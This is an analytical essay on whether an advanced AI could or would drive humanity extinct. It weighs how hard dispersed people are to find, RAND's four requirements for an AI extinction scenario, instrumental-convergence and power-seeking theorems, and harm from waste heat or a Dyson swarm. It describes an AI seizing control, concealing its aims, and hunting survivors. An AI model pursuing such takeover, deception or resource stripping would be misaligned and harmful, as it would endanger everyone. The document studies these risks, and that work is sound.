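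Radar works through cloud and at night. Laser pulses from an aircraft can pass through gaps between leaves, which is how archaeologists have mapped ruins under tropical forest. But the aircraft surveys the ground strip by strip, and people, unlike ruins, may move between passes.

Neither instrument can detect people deep in a cave or far below the surface of the sea. A search from above could find them only when they came out for food or water, or when their submarine returned for supplies. People with large stockpiles could stay hidden for months or years, but few communities live like that.

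Photographs of people who keep moving soon go out of date. If a band can walk 10 km in a day, then one day after a satellite photographs its camp, the band could be anywhere within about 314 km². After ten days, the area is a hundred times larger, because it grows with the square of the delay. A three-year-old photograph, like some of those used in the French pool search, would be almost useless to someone looking for them. Some satellites photograph nearly all land every day, but their pixels are several metres wide, so a small camp could take up only one or two pixels and go unnoticed.

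A searcher who sees a roof also learns little about who is under it. The Google dataset gives a building's position, shape and size, but not its use. A roof may cover a family, a store of grain or nobody at all. Governments and the United Nations use the data to estimate population and plan vaccination campaigns, according to Google's *How we used AI to build our newest Open Buildings dataset*. A reasonable average number of people per building can be enough for those purposes. But someone who wanted to account for every person would need to visit or watch each building, and would still miss anyone who lived outside.

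All this evidence comes from imagery that people collected on limited budgets, mostly for maps. An AI with the industry described in the previous section could take pictures far more often and from much lower down. That would overcome the problems of cloud and outdated photographs, and reveal most small huts. It would help much less with finding people in caves, and the AI would still have to send machines in close to see beneath a thick canopy. Being hard to see would probably still protect some people, but far fewer than when rulers had to send patrols on foot.

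### What RAND tried to find out

If even a few people are that hard to find, an AI might never be able to kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined this possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

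RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" tries to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. It examines how an AI might exploit three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. It considers only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors does not count as extinction.

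If something killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If that took 4,000 people, 199 of every 200 survivors would also have to die for humanity to go extinct.

The percentage doesn't show who would survive, which matters as much as the total. Communities would cut themselves off once they knew what was happening, and Vermeer calls the need to reach them anyway the key limitation on the disease scenario. An AI would therefore have to take further action against the survivors after its first attack. The human economy would have collapsed by then, so the AI would have to be able to keep itself running without people.

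That is one of four things Vermeer and his colleagues think an AI would need. It would also have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing for long enough. They concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any of the four.

The findings only partly supported the team's original hypothesis. Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone but "not completely out of the realm of possibility", and he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. The team judged that one of the three threats would probably leave survivors, but could not rule out that either of the other two might kill everyone. One of those two would act through the environment everyone shares, so an AI using it would not need to find anyone.

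*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, an AI kills most of humanity and then hunts down the few survivors. The scenario is a forecast in the form of a story. It assumes that the hunt succeeds and does not work out how much effort it would take, so it is not evidence that an AI could find everyone, or that it would bother to try.

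### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND had no reason to limit a future AI to three methods, and that nobody can reliably predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are.

Its more important objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. RAND's team mostly asked whether an AI could go straight from today's world to extinction, but conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Observatory points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI might likewise take control after harming relatively few people, and could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending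 the post adds that the AI would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years.

Another commenter thought that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to whether particular threats could cause extinction. That describes RAND's aim fairly, but the Observatory's point still holds, because the study's limits would not constrain an AI. Isolation protects people much less well against a lasting danger than against one that passes, since people who have hidden for two years will need food, medicine or a new well at some point in the next fifty.

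The Dutch example is weaker when applied to remote people, because the Netherlands had a government that could surrender on behalf of 9 million people, while a forest band that had never taken orders from any government would have nobody who could surrender for it. An AI could control every state on Earth without controlling the band, and it would need to find its members before it could do anything to them individually.

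More time would help an AI find people, though. Suppose that it searches the whole planet repeatedly, and each sweep finds half of the people still at large. If it starts with 800,000 survivors, about 3,000 are left after eight sweeps, and it needs about twenty to reach the last person. Real searches would slow down towards the end, because the people who were easiest to find would already be gone, and some of the others might have children. But an AI that could keep searching for centuries could make many more than twenty sweeps, provided that it kept control and still wanted to find them.

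### Hard to wipe out, or not worth pursuing

The claim that dispersal makes it hard to kill everyone is separate from the claim that it makes people not worth pursuing. RAND's study bears on the first, while hill villages were protected from kings largely because they weren't worth pursuing. Vermeer's account is sometimes reassuring about humanity as a whole, but a disaster that spared 800,000 people would still kill 9,999 out of every 10,000.

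In the example, the first sweep finds 400,000 people and the twentieth finds about one, using the same resources. An AI determined to cause extinction would have to carry out both. It might be able to stop slightly sooner, since *Extinction of the human species* counts it as enough if the remaining people can no longer sustain themselves or reproduce. An indifferent AI lacks the aim of extinction, which is the first of Vermeer's four requirements. It would stop searching once another sweep no longer seemed worth the resources, which might be long before the twentieth or even before the first.

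Dispersal therefore protects people better against an indifferent AI than against one that wants everybody dead, as long as the AI would be looking for the people themselves. If it wants the land they live on, being hard to find may not help, because it could clear a valley for a mine without ever detecting the family that lived there.

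## Would an AI want what remote places hold?

Kings raided the hills for captives because they needed labour. An AI with a large robot industry would need hardly any human labour, so what it could gain from remote places would be ore, water, sunlight and room to build. Miners and loggers seeking such things have already ended the isolation of many remote peoples. But miners and loggers sell to people, who usually want more. An AI doesn't need food or social status, so once it had the world's mines and power stations, it would need some other reason to want more land.

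### Why resources serve almost any goal

The usual answer is yes, because resources help with nearly any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, keep its goals from being changed and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and thought an AI would have them unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

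The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without any urge to, because the trouble from not doing so would interfere with their other plans.

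Bostrom argued that even an AI without rivals might keep gathering resources beyond a modest level, such as enough computers to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into more computers, spacecraft, backups or defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Gathering more would also become steadily easier, particularly once the AI could build probes that copy themselves, so it might continue even if each addition did little for its goal. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to protect it.

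He also named exceptions. An AI that lacked the technology to gather resources efficiently might judge it wasteful to try, and one that started late might find that others already held everything within reach.

### An agent that is indifferent to one region

These arguments were informal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of them in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to test claims like the physicist Frank Tipler's, that resources were so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

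Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state at each step. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. Each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, so the agent might have to obtain a spacecraft before it could do anything in a distant region. When it has finished, its score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

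*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent chooses the plan with the highest total. Suppose people live in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to that region if *U*ₕ is the same whatever happens there. It then has no direct reason to change anything in *h* or to avoid changing it, so it would act there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it borrows and produces something extra. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. They prove that an indifferent agent will take resources from *h* under every one of its best plans if three conditions hold:

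- There is a cheap lunch in *h* that the agent can carry out with resources its plan for the other regions leaves idle.
- The cheap lunch supplies what that plan needs.
- That plan scores higher than anything the agent could achieve in the other regions without help from *h*.

The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about *h*. Let *u* be the best score it can get elsewhere without using *h*, *U*⁺ its score elsewhere with resources from *h*, and Δ*u* the most that the state of *h* could matter to it. It will take resources from *h* whenever

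*U*⁺ > *u* + Δ*u*

If *u* is 100 and *U*⁺ is 103, caring about *h* by at most 2 will not stop the agent. If the agent could care by as much as 4, the theorem does not settle what it will do.

In this theorem, an agent "takes resources" if it performs even one action in *h* that produces something new, such as felling a tree. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone living in *h* would come to harm.

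The stronger conclusion, that the agent would strip the whole region, comes from an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, but burning permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1.

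Suppose the human region has four cells and the rest of the universe is four 0s. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it must burn two of the outside cells to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four human cells, it can change all four outside cells and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will burn all of the human cells, or all but one, whenever there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as cells in the human region.

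That condition guarantees that the agent always has a use for more energy. If there were only two 0s elsewhere, it would need to burn only two human cells, and the model doesn't determine whether it would burn the other two.

An agent that does care about the human region doesn't leave it alone either. It burns some of the cells and turns nearly all the rest into 1s. In this model, caring about a region means wanting it to be in a particular state, which may not be the state its inhabitants want.

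### Idle machines and perfect plans

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their proofs are simple, so the argument depends mostly on its assumptions. They assume that the agent always finds the best plan, which would make it more or less omniscient. They argue that a powerful system that only came close to this would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they accept that their model can't show when a real, limited AI would begin to do so.

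They also assume that the regions are independent, although real places are not. Other powerful agents appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. The score depends only on the final state, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer.

For remote people, the most important assumption is that the agent can use idle resources. An AI in the middle of an industrial expansion might have none. In the earlier aircraft example, a visit took 241 units if the aircraft was busy and 41 if it was idle, so a valley worth 100 units would be a cheap lunch only if the aircraft was idle. The definition also requires every step to return what it used, which a real solar farm can't do until it has run long enough to make up for what went into building it.

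Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from the model that anyone who claims an indifferent AI would leave people alone has to show that the resources where people live are not worth the effort of getting them. They think this would be hard to show. An average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living things on it contain roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy.

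On these figures, everything living on a square kilometre contains about as much energy as 2,400 tonnes of oil. But an AI could burn it only once, and the ground receives that much energy from the Sun every ten days. Solar panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight would produce that much every fifty days, so an AI that planned ahead would want the ground more than the forest on it.

These figures measure only the yield, and the comparison also depends on the resources needed to obtain it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not estimate what it would take to clear a remote valley, carry panels there and bring the energy out. They only point out that humans, with much poorer technology, have readily made a surplus from the Earth's resources.

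### Both the Sun and the valley

Nate Soares made the same point without mathematics in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, as long as it got more energy from each than it spent getting it. An oil company with a huge field will still drill a small one if it is profitable. Soares was answering the view, which many people hold, that an AI would ignore the Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere, above all in the Sun.

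The size of the Sun therefore has no direct effect on whether a valley is worth taking. It can have an indirect effect while machines are scarce, because a machine sent to the valley can't work somewhere better. An AI would then take the best sites first and move to poorer ones as it ran out of good places for new machines.

The table below shows how this could go, using invented yields and costs. The costs include the value of the machines' best alternative use, and I assume they follow Wright's law, with the same 20 per cent fall per doubling as before.

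| Site | Yield | Cost at the start | Doublings before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert plain beside a port | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Copper deposit near a railway | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| River gorge suited to a dam | 60 | 70 | 1 |
| Forest plateau with poor ore | 20 | 90 | 7 |
| High valley where a few families live | 5 | 100 | 14 |
| Bare rock in mid-ocean | 0.5 | 100 | never |

At first, the AI would take only the desert and the copper. The families in the high valley would be safe until industry had doubled fourteen times, which would take 14 years if it doubled every year.

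The last row covers the case where costs can't fall below 1 unit because moving machines and materials over a given distance always takes some energy. In that case, some places would never be worth reaching, and the margin would stop moving before it included the whole Earth.

That may be little comfort, because most places beyond the margin would be poor places to live. People need water, and plants or animals to eat, so they tend to live where there is a fair amount of energy. Hunters on sea ice could be an exception, because they live on seals and fish that have fed across a wide area of ocean, and the ice itself might offer an AI very little.

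Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Soares that the energy in the biosphere would speed up an AI's growth so little that even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would matter more. This is compatible with Soares's argument, which concerns an AI that has no such preference and would therefore still benefit from a gain of one part in a trillion. Soares says that whether an AI would care slightly about people is a separate question.

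### Goals that a limited amount can meet

Soares's argument also assumes that the AI's goals "can be better achieved with more resources". This is always true of an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. In the simplest case, an AI with resources *R* values them at

*U*(*R*) = *R*

One more site that yields *r* is then worth *r*, whether it is the AI's first site or its billionth.

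A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can fully or almost fully meet. A simple formula for this is

*U*(*R*) = 1 − 2^(−*R*/*K*)

where 1 means complete success and *K* is the amount that gets the AI halfway there. Each further *K* halves what is still missing. The value of one more site is now

2^(−*R*/*K*) × (1 − 2^(−*r*/*K*))

Suppose *K* is 100 and the high valley would yield 5 units. If the AI has nothing yet, the valley would bring it 3.4 per cent of the way to complete success. If it already has 1,000 units, the valley would add about 0.003 per cent, and if it has 3,000, about three parts in a hundred billion.

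This alone doesn't protect the valley, because the resources the AI would use to take it lose their value in the same way. An AI with 3,000 units has almost no use for another 5, or for the 4 it might have to spend to get them. Taking the valley would still leave it 1 unit ahead, and that unit is worth slightly more than nothing. The valley is safe only if the AI has some other reason to stay out, though a very weak reason would do if its goal is satiable. If the expedition carried a one-in-a-billion risk of ruining the AI's goal, an AI with 3,000 units would do better to stay at home. An AI with an open-ended goal could accept much greater risks for the same valley.

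Bostrom argues that even a goal that seems to have a definite end, such as making 32 paperclips, could lead an AI to gather resources without limit. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specifications. It could never be completely certain, so it could always check again. If each check had a one-in-ten chance of missing a mistake, it would leave a tenth of the previous doubt.

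An AI whose goal is to keep something in a certain state could use even more of this kind of insurance. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed. Pressing the button would take almost no resources, but protecting it for as long as possible against earthquakes, asteroids and worn-out parts could take all the resources the AI was able to gather.

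The formula for a satiable goal can also describe insurance, if 2^(−*R*/*K*) stands for the remaining chance of failure. Insurance would then have steeply falling returns, and Bostrom says that the paperclip AI would continue only if it had no better option. Gathering resources can also be risky, since an AI with more machines has more that could go wrong. At some point, another mine might add more risk than it removed. An AI with a satiable goal might therefore keep gathering resources after the goal appears to be met, but the argument from insurance doesn't establish that it would take every valley.

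An AI may also avoid gathering resources because it takes too long. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Such an AI has no reason to hoard resources or take anyone apart for their atoms, because that would delay the delivery.

### Drawing goals at random

The milk example doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to seek resources. So in *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an AI would probably do if nobody knew anything about its goals. He first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many things, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

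Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at very low cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the AI doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about its desires. The same objection applies to the table of sites above, which counts costs only in resources. If an AI disliked leaving its calculations for an hour, the table would omit that cost.

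Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia wants it. He assumes that these numbers are independent of one another, that they have the same average for every possible world, and that each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. He then proves that in any single choice between two actions, such as mining a valley or leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

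When Sia has three or more possible actions, some can be more likely than others, and Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards those that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities of the three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and he thinks new technology may well leave more to chance.

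He finds two further tendencies when Sia has to make a series of choices. In many cases it would probably keep its existing desires, and it would lean towards actions that give it more choices later. For example, suppose Sia can either accept today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will very probably wait on the first day, because it might like one of the many later prizes better.

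Gallow shows that an option can offer more choices later without offering more power or a better chance of survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia commits to a plan in advance, it will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the fear that a superintelligence would destroy humanity by default. But his proofs don't show that an AI would leave resources alone. He accepts that a preference for more choices may overlap with a preference for resources in particular decisions. A mine that supplies material for a thousand later projects seems a likely case. Even a 50% chance that an AI would mine a valley would put the people who live there in danger.

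His results also have little bearing on an indifferent AI. Sia has a separate desire for every possible world, so it will almost certainly value two worlds differently even if they differ only in whether the people of one valley survive. It is therefore almost never indifferent to those people, and it is as likely to want them dead as alive, whatever the ground contains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead assume that the agent doesn't care what happens to the region, so their theorem and Gallow's proofs can both be correct.

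Whether a future AI would be more like Sia or the agent in the Bit Universe is partly an empirical question. An AI trained to do certain tasks might care about those tasks and little else, which would make it more like the agent in the Bit Universe. Gallow deliberately sets aside how training would shape an AI's desires, but says that people who want to understand the danger should study it.

### When more power is always better

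In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He objects that theorems like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares depend on quite specific assumptions, such as separate regions, and so give limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Thorstad is harsher in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing, according to Tarsney, that the theorems don't prove what they are supposed to or strongly support fears of catastrophe. But Tarsney adds that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of good arguments for power-seeking, which doesn't show that it won't happen.

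Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He assumes that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and chooses whatever has the highest expected value for its goals. He proves that, whatever its goals are, the agent will almost certainly choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and also gives it more influence in every direction. If the first only adds some possibilities to the second, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first.

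An all-purpose resource such as energy comes close to increasing an agent's influence in every direction, though Tarsney warns that this claim is quite idealised. His proof doesn't depend on how much influence the agent gains, so even a very powerful AI would want the energy from one more valley if getting it took no effort or resources and ruled out no other option.

As Tarsney points out, real choices nearly always rule out other options. An AI that mines a valley loses the valley as it was. If it might later want to study the plants or people there, it could keep more options open by controlling the valley and leaving the ore in place. Tarsney's result therefore supports taking control of remote places more clearly than it supports using them up.

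He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Option B lets it pick one outcome and raise its probability to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one always succeeds under A, and succeeds five times out of six under B. An agent that wants only one outcome succeeds a third of the time under A and half the time under B. So we can't tell which option an agent would see as giving it more power without knowing something about its goals.

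Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome, which would help with nearly every goal. Most such agents would therefore be tempted to seek it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised AI must maximise expected value. But he notes that a 50/50 chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

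This exception gives an AI a reason to take over, but a much weaker reason to want the last remote valley afterwards. An AI that already controlled nearly everything would gain very little influence from a few more tonnes of copper. If its goal was open-ended, it would want the copper anyway. If its goal was easy to satisfy, it would have more use for ways to prevent the few outcomes it disliked than for copper, and it might care about the people in the valley only if they could cause one of those outcomes.

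## Could people be harmed without being targeted?

Even if an AI found nothing worth taking in a remote valley, the people there could die from what it did elsewhere. A village that a king ignored was mostly safe from him because his fields, roads and soldiers affected only the places near them. Some harm did travel farther, such as epidemics that followed the trade routes, but nothing a kingdom did on the rice plains changed how much sunlight reached the hills of Zomia.

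Modern industry already affects people who live far from it. Chemicals from distant factories have turned up in the bodies of Arctic hunters, and rising seas threaten Pacific islanders who have burned hardly any fuel. A ruler's calculation of whether to control a place or leave it alone doesn't include this kind of harm. An AI could correctly conclude that a remote valley was not worth controlling and still make it uninhabitable through industry elsewhere.

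### The heat from using energy

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A motor warms itself and the air around it, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. An efficient machine does more with the same energy, but that energy still becomes heat. Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

Waste heat warms the Earth very little at present. People use about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

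Added heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would be 1,200 terawatts, about 60 times present energy use. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach that level after about six doublings, which would take about 140 years at 3 per cent annual growth but six years at the yearly doubling that Binder estimates for a robot economy.

A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming comes down to

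Δ*T* = *T*₀ × ((1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1)

Here *T*₀ is Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and *q* is the added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. If *q* is 0.01, the warming is about 0.7 °C.

This leaves out climate feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam say their formula therefore probably gives too low a figure, but they don't estimate by how much. Research on carbon dioxide allows a rough correction. Doubling the amount in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre, and most climate scientists expect this to cause about 3 °C of warming once the feedbacks have acted. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, which at the same rate would cause a little under 2 °C of warming.

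People could probably survive that, but the next few doublings would be much worse. Balbi and Lingam collected estimates of how much warming would be dangerous, and running their formula backwards gives the energy use that would cause it.

| Warming before feedbacks | Possible effect | Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
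| 0.7 °C | Similar to several decades of recent warming | 1% | 60 | 6 |
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 500 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 18% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 42 °C | Earth begins to lose its water to space | 72% | 4,300 | 12 |

Because of feedbacks, each of the dangerous levels would probably be reached a little over one doubling earlier. An industry a thousand times the size of today's would be well within the physical limits that Binder accepts, but if its energy use had also grown a thousandfold, much of the Earth would be too hot for people.

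The oceans would slow the warming at first. At 1 per cent, the added heat would take about four years to warm the top 100 m of the sea by 1 °C, even if none of it escaped. At 72 per cent, it would take less than three weeks.

Balbi and Lingam use a very simple climate model, which treats the whole planet as one surface with one temperature. They compared it with a published simulation of how much waste heat might warm the United States and western Europe by 2100. Their model gave 0.36 °C and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the model did reasonably well for a small amount of heat. Nobody can check it against a case as extreme as the last row of the table.

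The conclusion depends very little on the details, however, because repeated doubling soon outgrows any saving. If an AI could somehow keep nine-tenths of its energy from turning into heat, it would delay each row by just over three doublings. Balbi and Lingam find that an energy supply growing by about 1 per cent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable in less than a thousand years, and at Binder's rate this would take about twelve years.

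### Where the energy comes from

Some energy sources warm the Earth more than others. Nuclear power releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and a power station in orbit beams down energy from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. All the energy they deliver becomes extra heat that the Earth has to radiate into space.

Solar panels on the ground collect light that was coming anyway, most of which the Earth would have absorbed without them. They add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model,

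added heat = light collected × (*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ)

where *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth normally reflects, about 0.3, and *A*ₛ is the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30 per cent of the light they collected.

This makes solar power look slightly better than it is, because it counts all the collected light as useful energy. A typical panel turns only about a fifth of that light into electricity. On pale desert that reflects 30 per cent of the light, a black panel would therefore add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about 3 for a nuclear power station. Panels over dark forest or open sea would add very little, since those surfaces already absorb nearly all the light.

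An AI that relied on ground-level solar power could thus grow much more before it overheated the planet, but to generate 1,200 terawatts, ordinary panels would have to cover roughly a fifth of the world's land. Many people would lose their homes and farms to the panels.

Burning fossil fuels would do damage sooner than waste heat would. An industry 60 times the size of today's, running on the same mix of fuels, would emit about as much carbon dioxide every year as people have emitted since 1850. Known reserves would last only a year or two at that rate, so an AI couldn't fuel its growth this way for long, but it could change the climate drastically before it switched to another energy source.

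### Collectors around the Sun

An AI that wanted far more energy than the Earth could supply would have to get it from the Sun, which gives off about 3 billion times as much as the Earth absorbs. It could use a Dyson swarm (often called a Dyson sphere), a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than the Earth is, they would block some of the Earth's sunlight. If they were spread evenly around the Sun and blocked a tenth of its light, the Earth would lose about a tenth of its sunlight.

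In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) modelled how quickly a civilisation could build such a swarm, as a step towards sending probes to other galaxies. They proposed taking Mercury apart. Automated mines would launch material into space, where factories would make it into collectors, and the collectors would beam energy back to run more mines.

"Eternity in Six Hours" starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It assumes that a third of the energy the collectors intercept reaches the mines in usable form, and that a tenth of this is used to lift material off the planet. It also assumes that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and that turning the material into collectors and putting them in the right orbit takes five years.

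On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days. Most of the mining happens in the last four years, because each new batch of collectors speeds it up. Collectors take five years to put in place, so most would start work between about year 32 and year 36. The Earth would therefore have almost normal sunlight for three decades and then lose nearly all of it in about four years.

In a talk about the same model, Armstrong guessed that people could set up the first square kilometre in about 15 years "if the entire world felt like it". An AI with a large robot industry might be quicker.

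People would be harmed well before all the sunlight was blocked. By the formula used for waste heat, losing a tenth of it would cool the Earth by about 7.5 °C before feedbacks, which is more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and pre-industrial times. The collectors would give off waste heat as infrared radiation, and any that reached the Earth would reduce the cooling. But plants can't grow on infrared, so a nearly complete swarm would end farming even if it kept the planet warm.

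### Leaving a gap

An AI could avoid this by leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The gap would have to be much wider than the Earth, because someone on the ground would need to see the Sun's whole disc through it. If the sphere were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would be about 860,000 km across. That is only about one part in 70,000 of the sphere's area, but the gap would have to move round the Sun with the Earth.

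Keeping a ring permanently empty would give up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. It also wouldn't work with collectors that orbit freely, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. Each collector could instead turn edge-on to the light for the roughly five hours it takes to cross the gap. The AI would have to keep the collectors doing this for as long as anyone lived on Earth, and clear away any that broke down in the wrong place.

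None of this sounds hard for an AI that could dismantle a planet, but it would have to be done deliberately, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to do it.

### Could anyone take Mercury apart so fast?

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would allow people to build, without knowing how to build it. The timetable is a calculation about machines that don't exist, and it may be far too optimistic.

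A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that a large part of the Sun's output would be arriving at Mercury near the end of the project. If all of it turned into heat there, the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the best heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000. The post estimates that the mines would reach their limit after about two decades, and that overheating would add decades to thousands of years to the schedule.

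The range is wide because the heat a planet can shed rises steeply with its temperature. Under the post's assumptions, lifting all the material would take about 50 years if the machinery could work at 4,000 kelvin, but more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

The post also suggests that an AI could get round the problem by making much thinner collectors, which would need only a small part of Mercury, or by mining asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for collectors equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, but thought that most of the surface could be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The thermal objection is good evidence against a 31-year timetable, but weaker evidence that the Earth would keep its sunlight, because a swarm with a tenth of the planned area could still do great harm.

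### Which danger would come first?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could kill everyone without wanting anything on Earth. It could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere to capture its energy, and the Earth would freeze. In his reply, Christiano says that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important scenario and much easier to believe. He thinks an AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, although he guesses that avoiding this would delay the AI by only about a month.

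The arithmetic supports Christiano's view that an AI's industry would overheat the Earth before it captured the Sun's whole output, at least if that industry grows on Earth. Today's energy use would have to double only ten times for waste heat to make large regions uninhabitable, but about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Overheating the planet also requires much less new technology, because an AI could do it with more of the kinds of factories and power stations that people already build, though it would need fuel for them.

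But an AI that moved into space early might never overheat the Earth. Blocked sunlight would then be the main danger, and Soares's argument would apply in full. The time people had left would depend partly on where the AI found it easiest to build.

### What could prevent it

Moving growth off the Earth would remove most of the waste heat. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation could use its energy in space, where it can spread the heat over a much larger area, or on worlds where nothing lives. An AI would need to launch enough machinery to build an industry there, and then avoid sending much of the energy back to Earth.

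The AI might well want to expand into space for its own reasons, since there is so much more energy there. But it might do so too late for people, because many machines can work in air at 57 °C, which would be the Earth's average temperature in the last row of the table. An indifferent AI could also expand in both places at once, for the same reason that Soares's oil company drills the small field as well as the large one, so its move to space would help people only if growth on Earth stopped in time.

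A limit on energy use on Earth would do that. It would have to be permanent, because slower growth only delays the problem. Under Balbi and Lingam's model, halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time until energy use reaches a dangerous level, but that level stays the same. Everyone with a large industry would also have to respect the limit. Redwood Research argues that if several AIs shared power and some wanted to expand quickly, rapid expansion would happen unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

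An AI could delay reaching the limit by shading the Earth with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. But cancelling heat equal to 9 per cent of absorbed sunlight would mean blocking 9 per cent of the sunlight, and cancelling the 72 per cent in the last row would leave plants with about a quarter of their light.

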